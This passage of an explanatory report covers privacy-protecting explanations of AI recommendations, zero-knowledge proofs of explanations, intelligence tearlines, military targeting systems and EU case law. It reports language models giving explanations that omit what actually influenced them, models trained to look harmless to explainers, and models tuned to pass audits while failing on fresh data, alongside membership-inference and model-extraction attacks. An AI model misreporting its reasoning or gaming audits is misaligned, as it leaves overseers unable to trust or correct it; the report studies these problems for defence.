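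Developers can instead limit how far any one record can change the model at each training step, then add noise to the change. Any explanation computed only from the finished model keeps the model's privacy guarantee. However, some explanation methods also use a separate set of real records, which private training doesn't necessarily protect.

*Model Explanations with Differential Privacy* (Patel, Shokri and Zick, 2020) presents a method for protecting that separate set of records. The method fits a simple local formula, much as LIME does, and adds noise at every step. The error falls as the number of records grows and rises with the number of inputs.

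Each new explanation adds to the privacy loss, which epsilon limits. If the epsilons are simply added, 100 explanations with an epsilon of 0.1 each could have a combined epsilon of 10. Patel and colleagues reduce the loss by starting from earlier explanations of similar cases, which are already private. They can also produce new explanations from released ones alone, with no further privacy loss.

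Training a model with differential privacy protects its training records, but two exact explanations can still reveal the weights in the customs formula. Private training also does not protect the importer whose shipment the officer is looking at, because that shipment was never in the training data.

### What noise costs in practice

Noise in the points themselves could mislead an officer. For the shipment with a score of 9, the software might show 3.4 points for the new importer instead of 3. An officer who learns that the importer is an old firm would then calculate 5.6 and release the shipment, but the correct score is 6. If the software draws new noise each time, someone can also request the same explanation repeatedly and average the answers. Storing the first answer and showing it again prevents this.

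In their 2025 experiments, Allana and colleagues tested whether adding noise stops an attacker from inferring a person's sex, race or age group from an explanation. They used data on income, credit, reoffending and hospital patients. Adding noise to the finished explanations reduced the attack's success by up to 49.47 per cent, and increased it slightly in only 9 of 128 tests. Private training reduced the attack's success in 44 per cent of tests, probably because it hides whether a particular record is in the training data but doesn't hide the general patterns this attack relies on.

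Private training also made the models less accurate. On the credit data, accuracy fell from 75 per cent to 69 per cent with an epsilon of about 5, and to 38 per cent with an epsilon of about 0.01. Adding noise to the explanations did not change the predictions, and it barely changed most measures of faithfulness. That is surprising for noise strong enough to hide someone's sex, and may mean that these measures do not detect errors an operator would care about.

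Private training may work better with large sets of decision trees. In *Optimizing Local Explanations in Private Tree Ensembles*, Allana, Fletcher and colleagues (2026) used trees that split the data at random points, which helps protect privacy because the splits don't depend on anyone's record. They built each explanation from conditions in the best-performing trees. With strong privacy, membership inference did no better than guessing, and the explanations stayed consistent with the non-private ones when there were more trees. An operator could still read too much into a cut-off such as "income above 20,000", which the software may have picked at random.

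In *DeepLeak*, Ben Hmida, Sbeih and colleagues (2026) tested lighter protection for 15 explanation methods on three sets of images. For methods with no settings to adjust, they limited extreme attributions, set weak ones to zero and added noise. For the others, they searched for settings that leaked less. SHAP, for example, leaked less when it scored a few large regions of an image, but it would then show a customs analyst less precisely which parts of an X-ray mattered.

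These changes reduced membership leakage by 46.5 to 95 per cent and lowered utility by at most 3.3 per cent on average. The table shows the share of training images that the attack identified while wrongly flagging 0.1 per cent of the images not used for training.

| Explanation method and images | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP, everyday objects in 10 classes | 5.04% | 0% |
| LIME, everyday objects in 10 classes | 10.26% | 0.12% |
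| Integrated Gradients, traffic signs | 43.52% | 15.88% |
| Anchors (if-then rules), everyday objects in 100 classes | 43.32% | 20.02% |

The last two rows still show serious leaks, and the method offers no formal guarantee against a better attack. Ben Hmida and colleagues measured "utility" by how little an explanation changes when the image changes slightly, because a measure of fidelity gave inconsistent results across methods. A heatmap that was identical for every image would get a perfect score but be useless, so the 3.3 per cent doesn't show that operators would find the explanations almost as helpful.

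Small changes to an explanation may not hinder model extraction. Oksuz and colleagues report an experiment in which Yan and others slightly altered explanations to stop attackers from copying image models. The accuracy of the copies changed by only 0.49 percentage points on one set of images and 0.65 on another.

Protection can also fail because it covers only one of the model's outputs. A defence called MemGuard adds noise to a model's confidence scores but not to its explanations. When Liu and others attacked models protected by MemGuard, their attacks still scored 0.872 to 0.885 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5.

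### Private counterfactuals

An exact counterfactual reveals the threshold for one combination of importer and route. A less precise answer can protect the threshold, but the error must be in the direction that keeps the answer true. For the example shipment, "No inspection at 10 per cent below" is true because the score would be 5.5, but "No inspection at 25 per cent below" is false because the score would be 6.25.

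The software should therefore describe a change that would have been enough, without implying that it was the smallest one. The officer then loses some sense of how close the case was. If the software varies its safety margin at random, someone who collects many answers can estimate the limit from the largest shortfall it ever accepts. A fixed set of answers, such as 0, 10, 30 or 50 per cent, reveals less.

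Oksuz and colleagues describe a version by Ezzeddine and others that uses differential privacy. It made copies of the model less accurate, closer to the accuracy of copies trained without counterfactuals, while the private counterfactuals kept some of their usefulness. But privacy can make the advice harder to follow. Pawelczyk and others warn that private training may move a model's decision boundary, so that people have to change more to get a better result.

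### Secure hardware and joint computation

Some processors can run a program in a protected area of memory that even the computer's owner is not supposed to be able to read. Before anyone sends data, the chip can produce a signed statement identifying the program inside. The software company could run its model and explanation software this way on the customs authority's server, without revealing the model's weights to the authority or seeing the declarations itself.

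The officer would see the same information on the screen, but the authority's technicians would find it harder to trace faults. The protection depends on the chip and its manufacturer, and researchers have repeatedly found ways to extract secrets from such hardware. The protection also ends when the result leaves the chip, so if the result is a set of exact points, the officer can recover the weights as easily as before.

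Secure multiparty computation does not rely on one chip, because several organisations calculate a result together on data that none of them can read alone. Jetchev and Vuille (2025) use it to calculate Shapley values for models built from decision trees. Multiparty computation is usually much slower than ordinary computation, and its protection fails if enough of the organisations secretly pool their data.

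### ExpProof: proving where an explanation came from

When a model is secret, the person receiving an explanation can't tell whether it came from that model. A bank could use one model to refuse a loan and a more innocent-looking one to explain the refusal. Yadav, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *ExpProof*, built a system to prevent this. It uses a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that someone did a calculation correctly without revealing its secret inputs. The system works as follows:

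1. The bank publishes a commitment to the model's weights. This is a short code that hides the weights but prevents the bank from swapping them later. The bank also commits to a random number. The model's general structure is public.
2. The customer sends their details and a second random number.
3. The bank combines the two numbers to generate variants of the customer's case, so neither side can choose the variants to suit itself.
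4. The bank runs the model on the case and its variants, then fits LIME's simple formula to the results.
5. The bank returns the prediction, the most important inputs with their LIME weights, and a proof that it followed the agreed steps with the committed model.
6. The customer's software checks the proof without seeing the model's weights.

The bank proves a lower limit on the error that any formula could achieve, and shows that its own formula's error is within 0.001 of that limit. It does this because repeating the whole search for the best-fitting formula inside the proof would be slow.

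Yadav and colleagues tested small models on income and credit data with 14 to 23 inputs. The neural networks had two layers of 16 units, and the random forests had five or six trees. Each explanation used 300 variants. For the neural networks, generating a proof took up to about 1.5 minutes on a server with 64 processors, and checking it took up to 0.12 seconds. The proof was at most 13 kilobytes. Converting the networks to the whole-number arithmetic that the proofs need reduced their accuracy by about 1 percentage point.

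Larger models take longer mainly because their own calculations take longer to prove. Proving these calculations took 42 seconds with two layers and 319 seconds with 40, while sampling and fitting took about the same time in both cases. Yadav and colleagues cite a 2024 system that needed 15 minutes to prove one run of a language model with 13 billion parameters. At that speed, proving 300 variants would take 75 hours. Newer systems may well be faster, but proving a LIME explanation of a large language model looks impractical for daily use.

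Plain LIME is also sometimes uninformative about a case far from the decision boundary, because every variant may get the same result. Yadav and colleagues offer a version that first finds a nearby case with a different result and explains that case instead. Its explanations were at least as faithful as plain LIME's, but a proof took 4.85 minutes, compared with 1.17 minutes for the equivalent plain version.

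### What the proof does not show

A valid proof doesn't show that LIME gives a good explanation, because the explanation still depends on which variants the software tries. A commitment stops the company from choosing a misleading range of variants for one awkward case, but the company could commit to a misleading range for every case from the start.

The proof also doesn't show that the inputs are true. If the database wrongly lists an old firm as new, the company can still prove that it calculated the explanation correctly, even though the score is wrong. The proof doesn't make the explanation safe to release either, because Yadav and colleagues guarantee only that the proof reveals nothing about the model beyond what the prediction and explanation already reveal.

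Even a correct explanation may mislead, because an owner can train a model to make biased predictions with harmless-looking explanations. Yadav and colleagues suggest adding a proof of training. *ZKBoost* (Melissaris, Polychroniadou and colleagues, 2026) provides one for XGBoost, a popular method for building models from decision trees. The proof shows that the owner trained the model correctly on a committed dataset, without revealing the model or the data.

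Correct training still doesn't guarantee a good model if the owner has chosen the data to deceive. Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026), in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, created training data that let a model pass a cryptographic audit with over 99 per cent accuracy. On fresh data of the same kind, it scored under 30 per cent. The cryptography worked as intended, but the owner knew the test data in advance. Luck and colleagues found six of nine published audit schemes at least partly vulnerable.

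The customs authority could avoid this by making the software company commit to its model and then testing the model on shipments the company has never seen. Each later test would need new shipments.

*NanoZK* (Wang, 2026) proves the outputs of language models layer by layer. *ZK-Value* (2026) proves Shapley-type scores for training records, which show how much each record contributed to a model, not why the model scored a particular case as it did. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) sorts existing zero-knowledge systems for AI into proofs of outputs, of training, and of properties such as privacy. It has no category for explanations, so ExpProof still seems unusual.

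Such proofs are probably less useful to an operator than a few facts to check. The customs officer wants to know whether the importer is really new, which a proof about the formula can't show. The proofs are more useful to an importer or reviewer who suspects that the company is hiding how its model works.

### One recommendation in three versions

The authority could combine several of these measures by writing the example recommendation in three ways. The officer, who has to decide, sees the most detail about the shipment:

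> Inspection is recommended because this shipment scored 7 points, and inspection starts at 6. The importer is new (3 points), the route is on the flagged list (2 points), and the declared value is 40 per cent below the benchmark (2 points). Analysts last reviewed the route's listing on 14 October. The score does not depend on the weight of the goods. If a fact is wrong, you can correct it and rescore the shipment.

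The supervisor looks for patterns across many decisions, and so gets less arithmetic and more background:

> The system recommends inspecting this shipment because the importer is new, the route is flagged, and the value is low. Of 20 similar shipments, 6 broke a rule. This officer overrode 4 of the last 50 recommendations. The route listing is based on a report from another agency, and analysts will review it in January.

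The importer receives a letter after the inspection:

> We inspected your shipment because of a combination of facts, including your firm's short import history and a declared value well below that of similar goods. If either is wrong, you can send us evidence. We may also use information we cannot disclose.

The last sentence has to appear in every letter, or it would reveal which routes are on the list.

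| Version | What it protects | What it gives away | What the reader can't do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officer | The informant, the rest of the route list, other firms' records | The weights and threshold; that this route is listed | Judge whether the reason for the listing still holds |
| Supervisor | The informant's identity and report, the exact weights | That another agency reported on the route | Redo the sum |
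| Importer | The weights, the threshold, the route listing | Two of the inputs | Work out what would avoid an inspection, or challenge the listing |

The officer's version does not hide the weights, so it relies on confidentiality duties and logs to protect them. An authority that considers the weights too valuable to expose this way could instead give officers codes and the rescoring function.

### Testing whether a coarser explanation misleads

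Every statement in the importer's letter is true, but a reader could draw the wrong conclusion. Allana and colleagues use a measure called sufficiency that can detect this. Sufficiency is how often cases with the same explanation also get the same prediction.

Suppose the authority takes 100 past shipments that had new importers and values 40 per cent below the benchmark, 10 of which used flagged routes. The letter's two reasons apply to all 100, but only the 10 on flagged routes score 7. The other 90 score 5 and would not be inspected, so anyone who thought the two reasons were enough for an inspection would be wrong about those 90 shipments. The authority could truthfully add that these two facts do not always lead to an inspection, without mentioning the route.

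A deployer could adapt ExpProof's measure of fidelity to test the explanations shown to officers. Yadav and colleagues sampled 1,000 points around a case and counted how often the explanation and the model gave the same result. The deployer could give officers either the full or the coarser explanation, ask them to predict the recommendation for slightly different shipments, and compare their answers with the system's. The difference in accuracy would show how much useful information the coarser explanation leaves out.

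The changes to test should include corrections that officers make in practice, such as finding that an importer is an old firm. A ranking would fail this test for the shipments with scores of 7 and 9 if officers assumed that removing a main reason always cancels the inspection. The test cases should also include wrong recommendations, because a shorter explanation might be easy to understand but omit the fact that would expose the mistake.

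The 2026 study of private decision trees by Allana and colleagues proposes measures of how much the rules in an explanation change when developers add privacy. These measures are not enough on their own, because a large change may only mean that the software chose another true reason, and a small change can move a shipment across the threshold.

If no coarser version passes these tests, the screen should show that the reasons are restricted and name someone with access whom the officer can ask. An officer who knows that a reason is missing can look for other evidence, but a misleading substitute gives the officer no cause to.

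## Giving reasons that rest on classified sources

A customs officer who sees that a reason is restricted can ask a colleague with access. In intelligence and military work, the restricted part is often the main evidence, and the person with access may work for another agency or country. An operator may be cleared to see a recommendation but not the source behind it. Intelligence agencies already had this problem with human-written reports, and the methods they developed are a natural starting point for machine recommendations.

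### When the name of an input is the secret

Suppose a system recommends stopping a ship and lists three inputs: "left port at night", "changed owner in June" and "captain's voice matched on satellite phone". The third input reveals that the intelligence service can intercept calls on that network and has a recording of the captain. If the captain found out, the service could lose a source that it also uses in other cases. Rounding the attribution scores or adding noise to them would not help, because the input's label reveals the source.

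A vaguer label such as "other reporting" hides the method but leaves the operator nothing to check. Highlighting the important words in a document can reveal as much as a specific label would. *More Questions than Answers?* (2024) describes a tool for cyber analysts that used SHAP and LIME to highlight the words in a computer program that counted for or against a classification. The highlighting was harmless because the analysts could already open the program. In an intelligence report, the highlighted words might be the ones that identify an informant.

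The problem is harder in a coalition. *Explainable AI for Intelligence Augmentation in Multi-Domain Operations* (Preece and Cerutti, 2019) considers operations in which the sensors and human sources belong to several partners. The country that produces a recommendation may then have no right to reveal the evidence for it.

### How analysts describe sources and doubt

According to the US National Intelligence University (NIU), Congress responded to the attacks of 11 September 2001 and a flawed estimate of Iraq's weapons by requiring, in 2004, evaluations of whether intelligence reports express uncertainty properly. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, sets the detailed rules in numbered directives.

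Directive 206, ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, asks analysts to describe their sources in three main ways:

- a citation, which lets a reader with the right access find the original report
- a source descriptor, which covers things like the source's access, motives and possible bias, and the age of the information
- a summary statement on all the sources together, including which matter most and which corroborate or contradict each other.

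The directive strongly encourages the summary statement but does not require it. Many military and police services also grade reports with a letter and a number. The letter rates the source's reliability from A to F, and the number rates the information from 1 (confirmed by other sources) to 6 (impossible to judge).

Directive 203, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), fixes the meaning of words for probability. Analysts can use either of two sets of terms.

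| Term | Alternative | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely | Probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% |

Confidence is separate from probability. It reflects the quality of the evidence and reasoning, so an analyst can have low confidence in a judgement that something is very likely. Analysts must not put a confidence level and a probability in the same sentence, because readers might confuse them. NIU reports that the 2007 version of the directive did not define confidence levels, and agencies used them inconsistently. The 2015 version lists factors that may affect confidence, such as the quantity and quality of sources, but still does not define the difference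 between "high" and "moderate".

### Tearlines

A tearline is a summary of a classified report that can be released to people who are not cleared to read the full version. ODNI's Directive 209, *Tearline Production and Dissemination* (2012), requires a tearline to give the substance of the report without identifying sensitive sources or methods, and its facts and judgements to be consistent with the original. Writers may leave out, among other things, anything that identifies a source and anything a foreign government supplied under restrictions.

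Agencies must issue an unclassified version, called a tearline, of some reports, such as unevaluated threat reports that name a specific American target or method of attack. The tearline for such a threat report must describe the source as "potentially credible" if the agency has a basis for thinking so, and otherwise as "undetermined". If an agency later changes its assessment of a source, it must promptly tell recipients.

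A recipient who needs a tearline can request one and propose the wording, but the agency that wrote the report must approve it. The agency generally answers routine requests within seven days and urgent ones within 24 hours. If it refuses, it must justify the refusal, and the requester can appeal to the agency's head. A customs authority could copy this procedure for officers who want to query a flagged route.

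### A reason rewritten for release

Suppose the informant's report behind the flagged customs route reads as follows:

> According to two reports, smugglers are hiding cigarettes in furniture containers on the Tuesday sailing. The first comes from a loading-dock foreman whom the service has paid since 2024 and who was right about 3 of 5 earlier shipments. The second is an intercepted phone call in which a freight agent repeats what the foreman said.

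A hurried writer might produce this summary:

> Smugglers are likely hiding cigarettes in household goods on this route. Two reports support this judgement.

There really are two reports, but both depend on the foreman. Suppose smugglers use one in five routes of this kind, and a report like the foreman's is three times as likely when smugglers are using the route as when they are not. The odds are then

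- before any report: 1 to 4, or 20 per cent
- after one report: 3 to 4, or 43 per cent
- after two independent reports: 9 to 4, or 69 per cent.

Counting the foreman twice changes the judgement from "unlikely" to "likely". A more careful summary would read:

> There is a 20 to 45 per cent chance that smugglers are hiding cigarettes in household goods on this route. The information comes from one source, whom the reporting agency considers potentially credible. The agency has low confidence in this judgement because it has no independent confirmation. It last reviewed the source on 14 October.

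The percentages are there because the word "unlikely" could mislead the officer. A 43 per cent chance that smugglers are using a route is a good reason to look inside containers shipped along it.

| What the writer removed | Why | What the officer can no longer check |
|---|---|---|
| The foreman's job and pay | They identify the source | Whether the source could have seen the goods, or had a reason to invent the story |
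| The record of 3 in 5 | The smugglers could match it to past seizures | How much weight "potentially credible" deserves |
| The phone call | It reveals a collection method | Whether a second report exists and depends on the first |
| Furniture and Tuesday | Few people at the dock know both | Which containers to open first |

The officer has to trust the agency's statement that there is only one source. With the hurried version, the officer could not have discovered the mistake.

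### What carries over to machine recommendations

Some of these methods suit software well. Directive 206 allows a sanitised copy to keep a document's identifier after all other source details have been removed, because the identifier is unclassified. An AI recommendation could carry the same kind of identifier. The operator would learn nothing from it but could pass it to someone with access. If the system also recorded which sources it used for each recommendation, it could warn every affected operator as soon as an agency withdrew a report, faster than people could.

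Software could also check whether sources are independent before it releases anything. This matters more for machines than for people, because a system may draw on several databases that hold copies of one report. Hughes, Carter and colleagues (2024) warn in *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* of a related problem, in which errors accumulate as one model's output becomes another's input. The system could trace these connections on the classified side and show the operator only the number of independent sources.

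The procedure for approving tearlines works poorly for AI recommendations. A person may take a day to approve the wording of an urgent tearline, and a targeting system may produce hundreds of recommendations in that time. Agencies could approve a list of reason codes in advance, but the codes could not describe an unusual case, and several codes that are harmless on their own might together identify a source.

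A machine's summary is also harder to check than a human analyst's tearline, which can be compared with the full report. A language model's full explanation may omit what influenced the recommendation, as the experiments with planted hints showed, so a summary could match that explanation and still mislead the operator. The deployer would therefore need a log of what the system retrieved, and in important cases could rerun the system without a particular source to see whether the recommendation changes.

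A system's score of 0.7 means "likely" only if the score is calibrated, which is hard to check because agencies often never learn the truth about a case. The score also doesn't measure the quality of the evidence. Hughes and colleagues propose that analysts reduce a model's technical measures to accuracy and past consistency, then combine the two into one rating of statistical confidence. This rating is simple enough for a busy reader, but it describes the model's general record, so an operator would still need to know whether the case at hand rests on one weak report.

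US agencies have begun to adapt their citation rules to AI. Federal News Network reports that an ODNI standard signed in December 2024 covers citations of public and commercial information, including AI-powered services. Readers can learn from a citation that a machine was involved, but not why it reached its conclusion.

### What analysts and officials ask for

Two British intelligence bodies commissioned a study from Hughes and colleagues at the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS), part of the UK's Alan Turing Institute. The researchers interviewed 30 people, mainly analysts and government officials, then ran an exercise in which 16 senior officials responded to an invented threat to an election. The officials received assessments based on the output of a fictitious machine-learning classifier.

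All the officials were uncomfortable with results nobody could interpret and wanted support from sources people could understand. They trusted AI more to detect that something had happened than to explain why. Only a minority asked for technical details such as how developers trained the model. When officials with expertise led the discussion, others dropped out of parts of it, and one said, "I just didn't feel confident enough to make a decision."

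Hughes and colleagues therefore recommend a plain summary for everyone, with technical details available on request. An earlier CETaS study reached a similar conclusion, finding that explanations tended to focus on mathematics and that data scientists, analysts and oversight bodies need different kinds of explanation, according to UKAuthority's *Turing Institute highlights potential of machine learning in national security intelligence*.

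Asking for corroboration conflicts with secrecy when the corroborating source is also classified. An official can ask for a briefing from someone who has seen that source. A soldier or police officer with minutes to act usually can't, and Hughes and colleagues did not study such tactical decisions. The officials in the study knew that researchers were watching them, which may have made them more cautious than usual.

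Researchers at PNNL, a US national laboratory, say it is still unclear how analysts use the uncertainty estimates that large AI models produce, or how those estimates affect analysts' reliance on the models.

### Military designs and policies

Some designers want every recommendation to come with its evidence. *A Proposal for an Agentic AI Architecture to Support Multi-Domain Decision-Making* (Braga, Barbieri and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for Brazil's armed forces in which a coordinating AI agent gives tasks to specialised ones. When the system estimates a threat from radar, intercepted signals and intelligence reports, the operator should see the chain of evidence as well as the estimate. A person must approve any recommendation that would affect weapons.

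Braga and colleagues would measure traceability as the share of recommendations that arrive with a complete chain of evidence, but they also want to limit access to what each role needs to know. These aims conflict whenever the operator is not allowed to see part of the chain. A fairer measure might record separately whether a complete chain exists for a cleared reviewer and how much of it the operator can open. The Braga proposal has no prototype, so nobody knows how often the two results would differ.

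Official principles are less demanding. The US Defense Department's 2020 AI principles include traceability, which means that relevant personnel should have an appropriate understanding of the technology and that its data sources and methods should be auditable. NATO's 2021 strategy states that AI should be "appropriately understandable and transparent". The UK Ministry of Defence's 2022 policy says that relevant individuals must appropriately understand AI systems and their outputs, and that designers must include ways to achieve this.

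The British wording is the most useful to an operator because it mentions outputs. But the words "appropriate" and "relevant" let each force decide who learns what, and none of the three principles expressly entitles an operator to the reasons for a particular recommendation. A force could satisfy the American wording with good documentation that only engineers and auditors read.

The EU's AI Act doesn't fill this gap, because it excludes purely military and national-security systems. The exclusion depends on a system's purpose, so a private contractor's targeting software is excluded too. Police and border systems concern security, but that alone doesn't exclude them. If a provider sells one product for both military and civilian purposes, the Act covers the product, though not its military use.

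In the customs example, the Act could cover the system that scores shipments but not the intelligence service's software for sorting informants' reports. The Act would then not require anyone to explain why that software had rated the foreman's report highly enough to pass on.

### Targeting systems in use

Officials have said more about the reach of fielded systems than about the reasons those systems display. The best-known American system is Maven, which began as a programme to detect objects in military images and video. The Pentagon's AI chief says it has replaced "six, eight, ten" systems for analysing data (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*). Having everything in one place may help an operator compare evidence, but it could also make two displays of the same report look like independent confirmation.

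Georgia Tech's *US Military Leans Into AI for Attack on Iran* (2026) cites a Washington Post report that US forces struck 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war, partly thanks to AI. That averages one target every 86 seconds, but the review of each target could have taken longer, since many teams can work at once and planners may have studied some of the targets for years.

In April 2024, +972 Magazine reported that an Israeli system called Lavender had marked tens of thousands of people in Gaza as suspected militants. One unnamed intelligence officer said they spent about 20 seconds on each target. That would be less time than Lithuanian customs analysts have for each railway wagon. Others described checking little more than whether the person was male. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants or predict who is one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing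 intelligence and said analysts must examine each target independently. The two accounts are hard to reconcile, and outsiders cannot inspect the system.

*When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that during the 2019 raid on the leader of Islamic State in Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that people had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. A commander can learn from such a detection that a vehicle is present, but not who is in it. Two men died and a third, Barakat, lost an arm. He said they were farm labourers on their way home. The US military rejected the claim of civilian harm and never released the results of a second review.

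Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, also found no evidence that early military AI reduced civilian harm in Somalia. A rise in harm after the military began using AI would not show that the AI caused it, because the number and type of strikes may also have changed.

Another strike shows why operators need to know how old the evidence is. On the first day of the Iran war, a Tomahawk missile hit a school in Minab and killed at least 168 people, according to UN and Iranian officials. Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*, reports that the building had been inside a naval compound until a wall appeared sometime between 2013 and 2016. These facts don't show whether AI helped select the target or what any reviewer saw. If a target file describes a building as part of a military base, an old date on that description gives a reviewer a reason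 to look for a newer image. A date rarely reveals a source, so it can usually stay in a releasable summary.

In September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* argues that analysts must know when to question a machine's recommendation.

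Braga and colleagues suggest measuring how long operators take to approve recommendations and how often they override them. A force could do this in exercises where some recommendations are wrong, for example because a building's use has changed or because two reports came from the same source. It could then publish the share of errors that operators caught, and how long they took, without revealing a real source or target.

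## Who may examine the secret parts

If an operator can't see the evidence behind a recommendation, someone else has to be able to check it. Courts and regulators can examine material that would be unsafe to give to thousands of operators or to the people whose cases those operators decide. European law increasingly relies on such reviewers for trade secrets and secret screening criteria. They can only check a recommendation properly if they understand the material and the operator can give them a record of what happened.

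### An explanation that contradicted the decision

The leading European case on trade secrets concerns the woman in Austria who was refused a €10-a-month phone contract because of a credit assessment by a separate firm, Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The firm told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". Austria's data-protection authority ordered it to explain its logic to her, and the firm went to court, arguing that trade secrecy excused it from telling her more.

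In October 2019 a federal court ruled against the firm, and the decision became final. The woman then asked Vienna's city council to enforce it. The council refused, saying the firm had met its obligation, although the firm had told her nothing new since the ruling.

She took the council to a second court, which saw clear signs that the explanation was false. The information the firm had given her, including a score, showed that she had very good credit, but the refusal was based on an assessment that she could not afford €10 a month. In Jacovi and Goldberg's terms, the explanation was plausible but apparently not faithful, and she had reason to doubt it only because she knew about the refusal.

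The second court asked the CJEU what the firm had to tell her. In February 2025 the CJEU answered that she could demand an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data to reach the result, however complex the calculation was. If the firm had produced one result for her and another for the phone company, it had to explain the difference.

The word "actually" makes this close to a legal duty of faithfulness, but the duty covers only decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. It doesn't protect companies, so in the customs example only an importer trading as an individual could rely on it, and only if no officer had taken a real part in the decision.

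### Why a formula is not enough

The second court had appointed an expert to say what the firm should disclose. The table applies the expert's list to the customs system and compares it with the CJEU's answer.

| What the expert wanted | In the customs system | What the CJEU said |
|---|---|---|
| The personal data used | New importer, flagged route, low declared value | The person must be able to understand which of their data the firm used |
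| The formula | 3, 2 and 0.5 times the inputs | Not enough on its own, and not always necessary |
| The value given to each factor | 3, 2 and 2 points | Not expressly required; saying how far different data would have changed the result may be enough |
| The ranges treated alike | A firm counts as new for, say, its first 12 months | Not expressly required |
| Other people's scores, to check the explanation | Scores of other shipments from the same months | If protected, they go to an authority or court |

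According to the CJEU, neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would satisfy the duty to explain, because neither is concise and intelligible. The explanation is meant to let people state their view and contest the decision. An importer whose long-established firm has changed its name needs to know that the system treated the firm as new. The number 3 would not help the importer notice this mistake, but it would help them work out whether correcting it changes the result.

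This part of the judgment also protects providers, since a firm can often give a good explanation without revealing its weights. But a short explanation in plain language is harder to check than a formula. The woman could understand "equal weighting", but it didn't account for the refusal. Someone with access to the calculation therefore has to check the explanation against it.

### Giving the alleged secret to a reviewer

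The CJEU held that if a firm believes a proper explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the "allegedly protected information" to the data-protection authority or a court. The authority or court then weighs the competing interests and decides whether the person may see all of the information, part of it or only a general explanation.

This stops the firm from judging its own claim, and it also limits legislatures. An Austrian rule generally denied people access to their data if access would compromise a trade secret. The CJEU found the rule incompatible with the GDPR because a country can't decide in advance what a reviewer has to weigh case by case.

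Suppose the customs authority made its inspection decisions automatically and sent a sole trader the letter from the earlier example, which gives two reasons but omits the flagged route. Unless a valid law restricted the trader's right, the authority would have to show the listing to a reviewer rather than simply declare the route secret. The reviewer might decide that the trader could learn that the route mattered but not why analysts had flagged it.

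A court can let the other side examine confidential material without making it public. The EU's trade-secrets directive, which the CJEU quotes, lets courts restrict access to documents and hearings to a small group and publish a redacted judgment. The group must include at least one person from each party and the parties' lawyers. These rules are for lawsuits about the misuse of trade secrets, so they don't automatically cover a request for an explanation, but a court could use a similar arrangement. The woman's lawyer could then have questioned the firm about its calculation but not published it.

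### When a human decision still counts as automated

Organisations could easily avoid these duties if any human involvement exempted a decision from the GDPR's rules on automation. The CJEU (2023) partly closed this loophole in a case about SCHUFA, the German credit-scoring company. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its methods, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

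The CJEU held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if another organisation "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to deal with someone. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases.

The CJEU's ruling places the duty to explain on the company that has the information. The court was worried that otherwise nobody would have to explain anything. SCHUFA could say it had decided nothing, while the bank generally would not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. A bank employee in this position is an operator who can't pass on reasons because the provider never supplied them.

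The CJEU did not say how often people must follow a score before it counts as the decision. Allegheny County's staff, whom the GDPR doesn't cover, followed their tool's default in 61 per cent of cases, well short of "almost all". Agreement rates can also mislead, because they include cases in which the officer had already reached the same view. A deployer that wants to show its officers really decide could record their judgements before they see the tool's output in a sample of cases, then count how often they change them to match it.

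SCHUFA and the bank were separate organisations, whereas a customs authority that runs its own scoring system can't claim that someone else holds the information. The CJEU's concern would therefore be smaller. But an officer who inspects every shipment scoring 6 or more adds no more judgement than the bank did.

The EU may soon change Article 22 of the GDPR, the provision behind both rulings. The European Commission proposed amendments in November 2025. According to EDRi (2026), a network of digital-rights groups, these would move the article away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) found that the member states appeared to have dropped this change.

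The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), a June draft of the member states' position, keeps the right not to be subject to a solely automated decision, but would clarify that an automated decision can be "necessary" for a contract even if a person could have made it. Companies might then automate more decisions and employ fewer operators, but would still have to explain the automated decisions. The draft would also let organisations refuse an access request if they can show that it is abusive, for example when the requester offers to withdraw it in return for a benefit.

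None of this is law yet. The member states agreed on their position on 21 October 2026, and *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that the European Parliament is expected to settle its own in February. Negotiations between the two can start only after that.

### Secret criteria for air passengers

Passenger screening is closer to the customs example than to credit scoring, because police and border authorities protect their methods from the people they are looking for, while credit firms protect theirs from competitors. Under a 2016 EU directive, airlines send booking records to a passenger information unit in each country. The unit's software compares the records with databases and with criteria that officials set in advance, and staff review the matches before passing any on to the police or other authorities.

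A Belgian human-rights group challenged the directive. In *Judgment of the Court in Case C-817/19* (2022), the CJEU ruled that the directive could stand only if countries limited their powers to what is strictly necessary. According to IEU Monitoring, units may check passengers only against databases of people or objects that are sought or under alert, and may not use self-learning systems that can change the assessment process without human intervention or review.

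The CJEU set this limit because, if nobody can tell why a program produced a match, staff can't review the match properly and the traveller may lose any effective way to challenge it in court. The wording could still allow a model that developers train once, examine and then leave unchanged. But an unreadable model is just as hard to review when it never changes, so the court's reasons still apply to it. A unit that wanted to use a fixed model would at least have to show that its staff could find out why a particular person matched.

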